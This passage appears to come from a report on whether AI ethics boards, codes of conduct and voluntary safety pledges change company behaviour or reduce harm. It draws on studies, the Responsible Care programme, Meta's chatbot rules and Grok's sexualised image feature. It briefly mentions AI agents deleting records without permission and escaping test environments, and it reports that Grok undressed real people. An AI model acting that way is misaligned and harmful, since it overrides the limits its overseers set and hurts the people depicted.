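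Boards also had more success when they asked for a delay. None of these bodies is known to have permanently stopped a finished product that managers were determined to sell. Axon agreed not to sell face recognition for the time being, and later paused its drone project. OpenAI's committee asked for delays. A company can usually fit a delay into its plans, but abandoning a product means writing off the work and perhaps leaving the market to a competitor.

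A third feature was some support from outside the board. Axon's members could speak to the press, and OpenAI's committee is backed by an agreement with a state government. The 2023 directors had almost no outside support when they needed it. Members' independence alone helped much less. Everyone on Google's council was an outsider, and so were most members of the Axon board whose vote Smith disregarded.

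With so few cases, these patterns could easily be coincidences. The cases that become public are also unusual, because dramatic resignations make the news but outsiders don't hear about a product team that drops an idea because it expects the board to object. The public might never have heard of the two delays at OpenAI if Musk had not sued. Some boards may have prevented a lot that nobody outside their companies knows about.

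But the same secrecy hides failures. The trial also produced the testimony about GPT-4 in India, information no board had volunteered. Undisclosed successes therefore can't simply be counted in the boards' favor, because nobody knows how many failures also stayed secret.

A company could settle much of this by publishing a short record of each objection, listing the model concerned, what the board asked for, what managers did and how long it took. It could leave out commercial secrets and publish months later. OpenAI could start with the annual public report on progress towards its mission that its agreement with California requires. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in the first report when the committee has delayed a release and what it was told before the Hugging Face attack.

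## Do codes of conduct change what staff and companies do?

An ethics board hears about a few big decisions a year. Codes of conduct are supposed to guide the thousands of smaller ones employees make, such as whether to collect another piece of customer data or report a fault a week before a launch, but employees can ignore them. Companies also write codes and pledges about what they will test, disclose or refuse to build, which they can later rewrite.

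### Developers who read a code and developers who didn't

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the ACM, one of the main professional bodies in computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals, most of them over 40, to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code and showed them a short version. Everyone then chose between two courses of action in each of 11 dilemmas, or said they were unsure. Most of the dilemmas came from questions developers had posted online.

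Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the company's software recognised emissions tests and made cars run more cleanly during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software that cheated a test, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't seen it.

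Knowing about the scandal was associated with a larger difference. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from principles. That is plausible, but students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

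The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a gap usually has to be close to 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code added to that message. And participants only said what they would do at an imaginary company, with no manager to please and no penalty for breaking the code. The result is good evidence that showing developers a code once does little, but weaker evidence about a code that an employer enforces.

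### Why 79 studies of business codes disagree

Researchers have studied ordinary business codes for much longer than AI codes. Kaptein and Schwartz's *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008) found 79 studies of whether such codes work, with very mixed results.

| Finding | Studies | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Codes work | 35% | Business students in a simulation made fewer unethical decisions about kickbacks after a letter from the company president supporting ethical behaviour |
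| Codes work weakly | 16% | Financial executives were more likely to use their company's code in strategic decisions when market stakeholders pressed them to |
| No significant effect | 33% | Telling people that a code protected anyone who reported a boss's false figures changed their decisions by only 3% |
| Mixed | 14% | In an exercise with students, a code made a difference only if it carried sanctions |
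| Codes backfire | One study | Employees thought worse of ethics at work when their company had a code but did nothing else to support it |

Kaptein and Schwartz attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers did the studies. Researchers differed on whether a code meant a page of values or detailed rules, and on whether to look for less fraud or a better company reputation. In 61 percent of the studies, they asked people for their impressions of what happened at work, and questionnaires tended to give the most favourable results. In one survey, 91 percent of managers were satisfied with their own company's code, which shows very little about how anybody behaved.

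Only four studies used more or less objective records of conduct. One compared 485 American manufacturers and found that codes had a slight but not significant effect on how often federal agencies took action against them. Comparing companies in this way is hard to interpret because a company may adopt a code after getting into trouble. A study of Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport avoided part of this problem by measuring conduct before and after the airport introduced a code. Damage to company vehicles fell by 25 percent within six months. But the study covered only one organisation, Kaptein was one of the researchers, and drivers may take better care of vehicles for many other reasons.

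Later research suggests that how a company supports its code matters more than whether it has one. In *Toward Effective Codes*, Kaptein (2011) found that having a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour people observed at work. A model that also included the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers backed it explained 32 percent. These are correlations, and well-run companies may do all of these things and behave better for other reasons. A 2010 meta-analysis of unethical choices at work, by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, could detect no effect from merely having a code after allowing for other features of the workplace, but enforcing one went with fewer unethical choices.

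The underlying evidence is weak. *The Ethics of Codes of Ethics*, a study from the Australian National University, finds that many of the original studies are poor and that there are few meta-analyses. Most of this research also concerns kickbacks, fraud and false accounts, where employees usually know which choice is dishonest. An engineer deciding whether an agent's error rate is acceptable may want to follow the code but not know what it requires.

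### What happens to staff who object

Someone usually has to notice that a product conflicts with the company's principles and say so. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former AI ethics workers at technology companies. The interviewees reported that few colleagues opposed ethics in principle. Product teams were generally friendly but said they had no time before the launch.

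Ethics workers rarely had the authority to insist on a change, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". Companies rewarded staff for revenue or numbers of users, which are easier to measure than prevented harm. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that made persuasion possible, and one intern working on ethics had three bosses in three months.

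Academics had publicly criticised one large company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. A director there told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team because, he said, the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up.

Objecting to a launch could damage a person's career, since promotion depended on meeting deadlines and targets. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one who had to blow the whistle, without any protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black researcher who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her.

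Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined to talk because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may therefore over-represent people with complaints or leave out those with the most to lose. It can't show how common these experiences are.

*Is your AI a witness for the defense or prosecution?* (Lu, 2026) describes early evidence from a larger survey, still under way, of 533 people who work with AI in four countries. They often notice problems early, but companies tend to manage the problems informally without anyone formally raising them. Lu, a researcher at the business school IMD, gives no figures for this, so it is only a preliminary sign that the pattern extends beyond Ali and colleagues' interviewees.

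A company may have no record of objections even if some staff had concerns. Directors who ask how many concerns staff raised last year may then hear that there were none, and conclude that the code of conduct is working.

Some AI companies have policies to protect staff who speak up. Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy promised an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation, and no contract terms that would discourage former staff from raising safety concerns in public. How a company treats critics is better evidence of protection than its policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, finds Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but undermined by the company's conduct. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting a memoir about the company, with a fine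 of $50,000 for each breach. Meta argued that she had signed a non-disparagement agreement. That case will probably influence an engineer with doubts about a chatbot more than the policy will.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and research into AI's risks to society. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Two researchers answered every question for each company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

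The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13 percent, although it had signed a year later than most of the others. Companies scored highest, at 92 percent, on marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them. Half of the companies got full marks because they made no such products, but the eight that did still averaged 84 percent.

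Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging about 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some may have had good security but not disclosed it, because publishing the details could help a thief. Secrecy is a less likely explanation for the next-lowest score, an average of 34 percent for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, because a company that wants these reports benefits from advertising the reward.

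Every company reported what its models could do, but only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real power. Reporting what a model can do also helps to sell it, whereas giving these teams real power can delay a sale.

The scores don't show that the commitments changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers were already doing more of what the commitments required. A company could score well without changing what it did. Nobody had set up a way to check progress, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence.

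Lu's earlier study of 1,704 American public companies suggests that monitoring matters. Disingenuous ethical language went with weaker social performance, but the link was weaker at companies that were monitored more closely. Monitoring may make companies behave better, or it may just make them more careful about what they claim.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The next major round of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more specific about the document each company had to produce. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more joined later, and 12 companies had published a framework by the time of that review.

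*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. The paper also lists six signatories, including the French company Mistral, that had published no framework.

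Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything. The gap was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where companies could have copied arrangements from banks.

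Many of the frameworks are so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has broken them. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", without naming who decides. If an AI developer promises to consider a pause and then carries on, outsiders cannot tell whether it considered one.

These scores measure only what companies promised, and companies don't always keep their promises. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the published test results that its framework had led people to expect. The Future of Life Institute's index covers conduct as well as promises. In July 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies, using evidence up to early June. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers chose their own weightings and relied heavily on companies'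 disclosures, so small differences between grades mean little. They also found that leading companies had weakened earlier promises. This finding is more useful than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations. They awarded such points even when a company also did things that undermined the same goal. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a Meta document that strongly conflicted with protecting children.

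Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Under these rules, a chatbot could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. It could praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old in affectionate terms, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could also help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and it could make up damaging stories about public figures as long as the text acknowledged that the stories were untrue.

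According to Reuters, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesperson, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He also said the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta didn't release the revised version.

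The word "erroneous" suggests a slip, which is hard to reconcile with approval by several departments. The cutoff at age 13 also suggests that somebody had thought about where to set it. A charitable explanation is that people who write hundreds of rules about borderline cases can forget how any one of them would look to a parent, but the people who approved the document were supposed to catch that.

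Meta's code gave specific examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, and it reached the people who did the work. Critics of ethical principles often ask for both features, which make a code more likely to influence a product whether or not its contents are good. Meta's rules allowed chatbots to flirt with children, so a contractor who followed them faithfully could have helped train a chatbot to do so and cited the rules as permission.

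Writing the rules down did make Meta easier to hold to account. Reuters could quote them, and a US senator announced an investigation within a day. If Meta had left these decisions to each team's judgement, the same conversations might have happened with no document showing that the company had approved them. Later that month, after the press exposed the rules, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers. Nothing public suggests that Meta's own review process would have led to this change.

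### Pledges that companies rewrote

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons began as a concession to its staff. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

The pledge seems to have had some effect. A few months later, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

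In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

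Google's new wording is much harder to enforce, although the company was entitled to change its mind and there is a respectable case for helping a democratic government defend itself. Under the old principles, any employee could recognise a weapons project and object that Google had ruled it out, whereas now the employee has to argue about international law. The Future of Life Institute reports that a DeepMind engineer has taken Google to a British employment tribunal, alleging unfair dismissal after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

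The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, like Google, had moved away from earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Because these competitors dropped similar promises within two years, the promises probably depended on conditions that no longer held, such as staff with the power to insist on them and little demand from governments.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections, whatever its competitors did. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if it stopped while less careful developers carried on. It also said that it had become hard to prove whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the government action it had hoped for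 had not come. In place of the commitment, it promised regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals. It would still consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

A pause by one company may slow the field very little, so the argument about competitors has some merit. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and its original promise was valuable because it didn't depend on them. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges, in some cases by making them conditional on what rivals do. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure their risks against one another's, standards could fall across the industry without any company appearing to break a promise.

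xAI changed its framework with much less explanation than Anthropic gave. A draft from February 2025 set specific limits on dangerous capabilities and promised that outsiders would test xAI's safeguards. In July xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded the limits in the draft. The final framework, published in August, dropped those limits and replaced the promise of outside testing with a statement that xAI "may" give outsiders more information. The draft was never binding, so xAI broke no rule, but it appears to have dropped the limits because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

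A company can also behave better than its current code requires. In November 2026, nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, it delayed training its next model, although no commitment required it to. The delay was good for safety, but it depended on what Anthropic's leaders thought at the time, and a pledge is supposed to hold even when leaders would rather do something else.

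Anthropic did keep to another of its rules, even though doing so lost it a contract. Early in 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But when journalists later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he didn't know how the military had used it. He said the use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. A company can't reliably tell whether a customer kept to its rules if it doesn't know how the customer used the model.

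### Specific rules, regular checks and real penalties

Specific rules seem to influence conduct more than general principles do, whether the effect is good or bad. Google's weapons ban and Anthropic's limits on military use each identified specific work for the company to refuse, while Meta's rules specified what trainers were permitted to do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow its work on Astra. However, all these companies interpreted their own rules, and they may have cited them to justify decisions they had already made.

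The evidence for checks and penalties comes mainly from outside AI. Lu's study links monitoring to a smaller gap between words and conduct, and research on business codes links enforcement to fewer unethical choices. Researchers have very little to compare among AI companies, because few have said what happens to a manager who launches a product in breach of the code. The White House commitments had no built-in checks and their results were uneven, which is consistent with these findings but doesn't prove that checks would have helped.

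Kaptein and Schwartz recommend following several companies from before they introduce a code until long after. A large AI company could improve on this by introducing a new code to its product teams in random order over two years. Some teams would get only the document. Others would also get an independent check before each launch, and managers who skipped it would lose part of their bonus. Researchers could plant realistic warning signs in every team's test results, such as a log of an agent deleting records without permission. They would record how often someone reported the problem, whether the launch date moved, and what happened to the career of the person who reported it.

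That experiment wouldn't show whether companies keep their pledges, since nobody can assign pledges to companies at random. Researchers could instead keep a dated copy of every pledge and record each time its conditions were met, whether the company kept the pledge, broke it or rewrote it first, and how much keeping it would have cost. They would need access to the company's internal test results, because currently the company is often the only one who knows that a model has met a pledge's conditions.

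## Do boards and codes reduce harm?

A company can keep every promise in its code of conduct without making its customers any safer. Having a board or code, changing conduct, and reducing harm are different things, but people often treat evidence of one as evidence of the next.

Suppose the travel firm requires clerks to check the booking number before approving a cancellation. The firm now has a measure in place, and if the clerks follow it, their conduct has changed. But fewer customers will lose their holidays only if the check can reveal the mistake, and it can't if the agent took both the name and the number from the wrong customer's file. Complaints could also fall while the harm stayed the same, for instance if the firm moved its complaints form to a page few people can find.

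### How many companies have a measure

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers what 2,972 companies disclose about their use of AI. The sample is weighted towards large companies and includes energy, property and food businesses as well as technology firms.

| What the company reports having | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
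| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| A way to trace the ethical effects of its AI to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| A policy that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| An AI ethics committee | 3.8% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

Companies report strategies and high-level oversight far more often than they report the records and assigned duties that would help explain a particular mistake. The 15.4 percent figure is probably the most useful one for someone an AI system has harmed.

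A language model read each company's public documents and filled in an answer only where the text clearly supported it. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. Because the method relies on public documents, it would miss careful AI reviews that a company doesn't publish, and it would count an inactive committee as oversight if the company described it publicly. The report also gives two figures for the share of companies that follow a recognised governance framework, 13 percent and 28.7 percent. The lower figure fits its statement that nearly nine in ten companies don't publicly commit to any.

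The disclosures don't measure harm, so they can't show whether companies with ethics committees hurt fewer people than other companies, or more.

### The rise in recorded incidents

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. This increase seems to suggest that boards and codes are not reducing harm.

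The rise in recorded incidents doesn't show whether boards and codes reduce harm, because the count also depends on how much people used AI and what share of incidents reached the database. The table shows what the same increase would mean in four situations. The changes in use and recording are illustrative assumptions, because nobody has measured them.

| Assumed change in use | Assumed change in the share of incidents recorded | All incidents, recorded or not | Incidents per use |
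|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Up 55% | Up 55% |
| Tripled | None | Up 55% | Down 48% |
| Tripled | Halved | Roughly tripled | Up 4% |
| Tripled | Doubled | Down 22% | Down 74% |

The share of incidents recorded could have risen or fallen. More journalists now cover AI, but they may no longer report a chatbot error that would have made the news in 2023.

Incident counts also depend on the database. Human editors check each submission to the AI Incident Database, which makes its records more reliable but slower to appear. The database also leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. By January 2026 it was averaging 326 incidents a month, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

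A simple total also counts a minor error the same as a disaster. Many of the incidents are the work of criminals. Stanford HAI describes fraudsters who used deepfake videos to pose as the Chinese actor Jin Dong, and others who cloned the website of a bankrupt fabric retailer. An ethics board at an AI company might have made such tools harder to misuse, but the totals don't separate these crimes from failures of a company's own product, or companies with boards from those without.

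### What companies say about their own policies

A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey found that the share of organisations with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025. The share that had experienced an AI incident stayed at 8 percent. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent, and fewer rated their own response as excellent. Incidents did not become rarer as policies spread, although growing use of AI could have hidden an improvement.

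A quarter of respondents in 2025 nevertheless said their policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17 percent a year earlier. This is direct testimony that codes reduce harm, but it is weak evidence because the survey had no comparison group, so respondents could only guess how many incidents they would have had without a policy. The answers are also hard to reconcile, since about three times as many organisations credited their policies with reducing incidents as reported having any. Some may have been thinking of an earlier, worse year, but many were probably giving an opinion about harm that never happened.

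### Responsible Care and pollution

Economists have compared chemical companies that joined an industry code with those that didn't. The industry's reputation collapsed in the 1980s, above all after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 its main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

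Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. Each chief executive signed the assessment, and at first no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but expelled none for this in the programme's first decade. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Much of this would also apply to AI companies' voluntary commitments.

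King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions reports that American plants must file with the government and weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant with others of its size and type.

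After Responsible Care began, the yearly rate of reduction in toxic emissions rose by about 2 percentage points among members and about 11 points among non-members. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme would have looked like a success without this comparison. King and Lenox mention that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, which could explain the difference.

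Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, though that estimate relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme hadn't sped up members' progress than that it had slowed it.

The harder problem is that companies chose whether to join, and those with high emissions for their type of business were more likely to do so. A company with a serious pollution problem may improve slowly whether or not it signs a code. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by looking at each company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey may make its owner more likely to join. If the owner joins, its Louisiana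 plant becomes a member too, for reasons that have little to do with that plant. Comparing such plants with similar non-members gives a better estimate of the effect of membership.

The final version of their study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average, compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase cancelled out roughly four years of that decline. An earlier version also found no improvement, but it estimated an increase of only 7 to 9 percent, and only in some of its calculations, so the size of the increase is less certain than the lack of a benefit.

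### A better result for accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. They counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

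Before any adjustment, members' plants had more accidents than others, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The estimated benefit therefore depends entirely on how the researchers adjusted for the kind of company that joined. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the method. At some companies, a large share of emissions came from pollutants that the law required them to cut anyway. Joining cost these companies less, so they joined more often, and this reason for joining should have had no direct effect on accidents.

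The size of the effect is doubtful. It was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. The main model also implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.3 accidents of all kinds a year per 100 plants, but 6.7 of the kinds its codes addressed, which is impossible. Responsible Care may well have prevented some serious accidents, but the 69 percent figure is too uncertain to rely on.

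Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why the code helped with accidents and not with pollution. An accident costs the company money in liability and insurance, and managers can prevent many accidents fairly cheaply by paying attention. The programme encouraged this by requiring chief executives to sign the safety reports and face their peers at quarterly meetings. Cutting pollution often required expensive new equipment, and a company might gain little by emitting less because the law didn't restrict several of the pollutants.

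From 2005, members had to obtain third-party certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members and non-members at 1,136 facilities before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. But an AI company shouldn't assume that outside certification will make its code of conduct effective.

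### What carries over to AI

Responsible Care is evidence about industry codes, and it is very little help in judging whether an ethics board with the power to stop a release would prevent harm. It also operated alongside environmental and workplace-safety laws, backed by inspectors and fines, so the accident result doesn't show what a code can do by itself. The comparison with AI is also limited because a developer may replace its main product several times a year, much faster than a chemical plant changes.

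The lesson about incentives is more likely to apply to AI. When an AI agent cancels the wrong holiday, the travel firm has to pay a refund and may lose a customer, so a code that draws managers' attention to such mistakes could well reduce them. Other AI harms fall on people who never dealt with the company, and preventing them may mean removing a popular feature. These harms resemble pollution, and a code without penalties is less likely to reduce them.

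### Grok's sexualised images

The image-editing feature of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused harm of this second kind. The Independent reports that on 29 December 2025 users of X, Musk's social network, gained a feature for altering real photographs. They could remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. The people in the photographs didn't have to be xAI customers or know the feature existed.

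The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated how many sexualised images Grok produced over 11 days from a random sample of 20,000 of its 4.6 million images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million overall. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall. Because this second estimate depends on so few images, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

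The New York Times (2026) made its own count by using two AI models to analyse 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, then checking a selection by hand. The Decoder reports a more cautious estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two estimates don't conflict, because they cover different periods and different groups of people.

Both estimates rely on AI models to classify images as sexualised. The larger one also isn't a count of victims, because the researchers didn't assess whether people had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, and some people appeared in many images. Even if only one in ten images showed someone who hadn't consented, that would be about 300,000 images in 11 days.

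xAI's August 2025 safety framework was already in place and didn't stop this release. The company also had a recent warning. In July 2025, after an update that relaxed its safety filters, Grok had praised Hitler, and xAI had removed the posts and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies.

Elon Musk did not discourage the trend at first. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, he reposted generated images of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis. An employee who wanted to object that week would have had to contradict the owner in public or hope that someone senior would do so in private.

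Grok's image feature changed only after an international outcry. On 9 January it was limited to paying users, who could still make such images. Technical limits on undressing people followed on 14 January. By then several countries had acted against Grok, and a news report on LexisNexis describes bans and outrage from regulators and victims. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after the limits on X took effect.

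This order of events suggests outside pressure made the company act, though staff may already have been working on restrictions. The estimates of how many images there were came after the changes, so they can't have prompted them. X and xAI had the images all along and could have counted them in the first few days.

The case also gives little support to the idea of a responsibility gap. Users typed the requests and share the blame, but their requests were foreseeable. About two thirds of the product's output was sexualised, so a tester with a few photographs would probably have noticed within an hour. A board could have prevented much of the harm by asking for that test and insisting that xAI act on the result, though xAI might not have listened.

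### A study that could answer the question

A useful study would need a comparison group, a fair way of deciding which companies adopt a board or code, and a record of harm that doesn't depend on complaints or news reports. Companies that deploy AI customer-service agents would be good subjects because there are many of them and their agents make mistakes often enough to count.

An industry association or a large software vendor could recruit 600 such companies and divide them at random into three groups of 200. The first group would carry on as before for a year. The second would adopt a written code with specific rules, such as limits on what an agent may do without approval. The third would adopt the same code and also set up a review board with the power to switch the agent off. After the year, companies in the first group could adopt whichever measure worked better.

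Independent reviewers would then examine 1,000 randomly chosen cases from each company, without knowing which group the company was in, and decide whether the agent had harmed anyone. This would give a rate of harm per use, which the incident databases cannot provide. If agents harm a customer in 1 percent of cases on average, and companies typically differ from that average by about half a percentage point, a study with 200 companies in each group would have about a 90 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.8 percent.

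The researchers should also record what the company changed in response to the board or code. If a board met every month but the agents' permissions never changed, the board failed to change the company's conduct. If the company removed permissions and customers were harmed just as much, the rules addressed the wrong problem. The researchers would also need to check whether harm had moved elsewhere, since a company could improve its agent's record by passing every difficult case to overworked staff.

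To measure accountability as well as harm, the researchers could ask a sample of the harmed customers whether the company had explained the mistake and put it right.

The design would not work for the companies that build the most advanced models, because there are too few of them to divide into groups and the worst harms are too rare to show up in a sample of 1,000 cases. A developer could instead randomly assign its planned features to ordinary review or to review by a board with a veto, and outsiders could track the harm from each feature for six months. Features that looked especially dangerous would all have to go to the board, so the results would apply only to the remaining features.

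To compare developers, researchers would need a standard record of serious incidents and of how much people used each product, starting before the companies set up boards or adopted codes. King and Lenox had such a record because federal law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions from 1987 onward, two years before Responsible Care began.

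## Do internal measures work without outside enforcement?

Responsible Care's members already faced inspectors and courts, so we can't tell from the programme's record what a promise achieves when nobody outside the company can enforce it. Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) offers better evidence because it compares companies that made the same kind of promise, some of which regulators watched much more closely than others.

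### Factories that promised to police themselves

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency began waiving much of the usual penalty for companies that looked for their own violations, reported them promptly and corrected them. Short and Toffel treated a factory's use of this scheme as a promise to regulate itself. They used records from 1993 to 2003 of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to find out when such promises led to better compliance.

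Factories were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the factories had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Factories with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

Surveillance helped and threats didn't, perhaps because a manager who signs up to make a threat go away has achieved that on the day of signing and may do little more. Regular inspections give the same manager a reason to keep the promise a year later. The finding about poor compliers is harder for supporters of self-governance to accept, because it suggests that promises have the least effect at the companies that most need to change.

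Regulators don't choose at random which factories to watch, so part of the difference may come from the factories themselves. Air inspectors can also check a chimney's emissions against legal limits. Nobody has set a comparable limit on how often an AI agent may get out of its test environment, so closer surveillance of AI companies might achieve less until someone does.

### Why a warning carries more weight when outsiders can read it

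Suppose the travel firm's booking agent confuses surnames, and the safety lead at the company that makes it asks for a three-week delay to fix the problem. The delay would cost the company $2 million in sales. If no outsider will ever learn of the request, the manager deciding on it only has to weigh that loss against some annoyed travellers.

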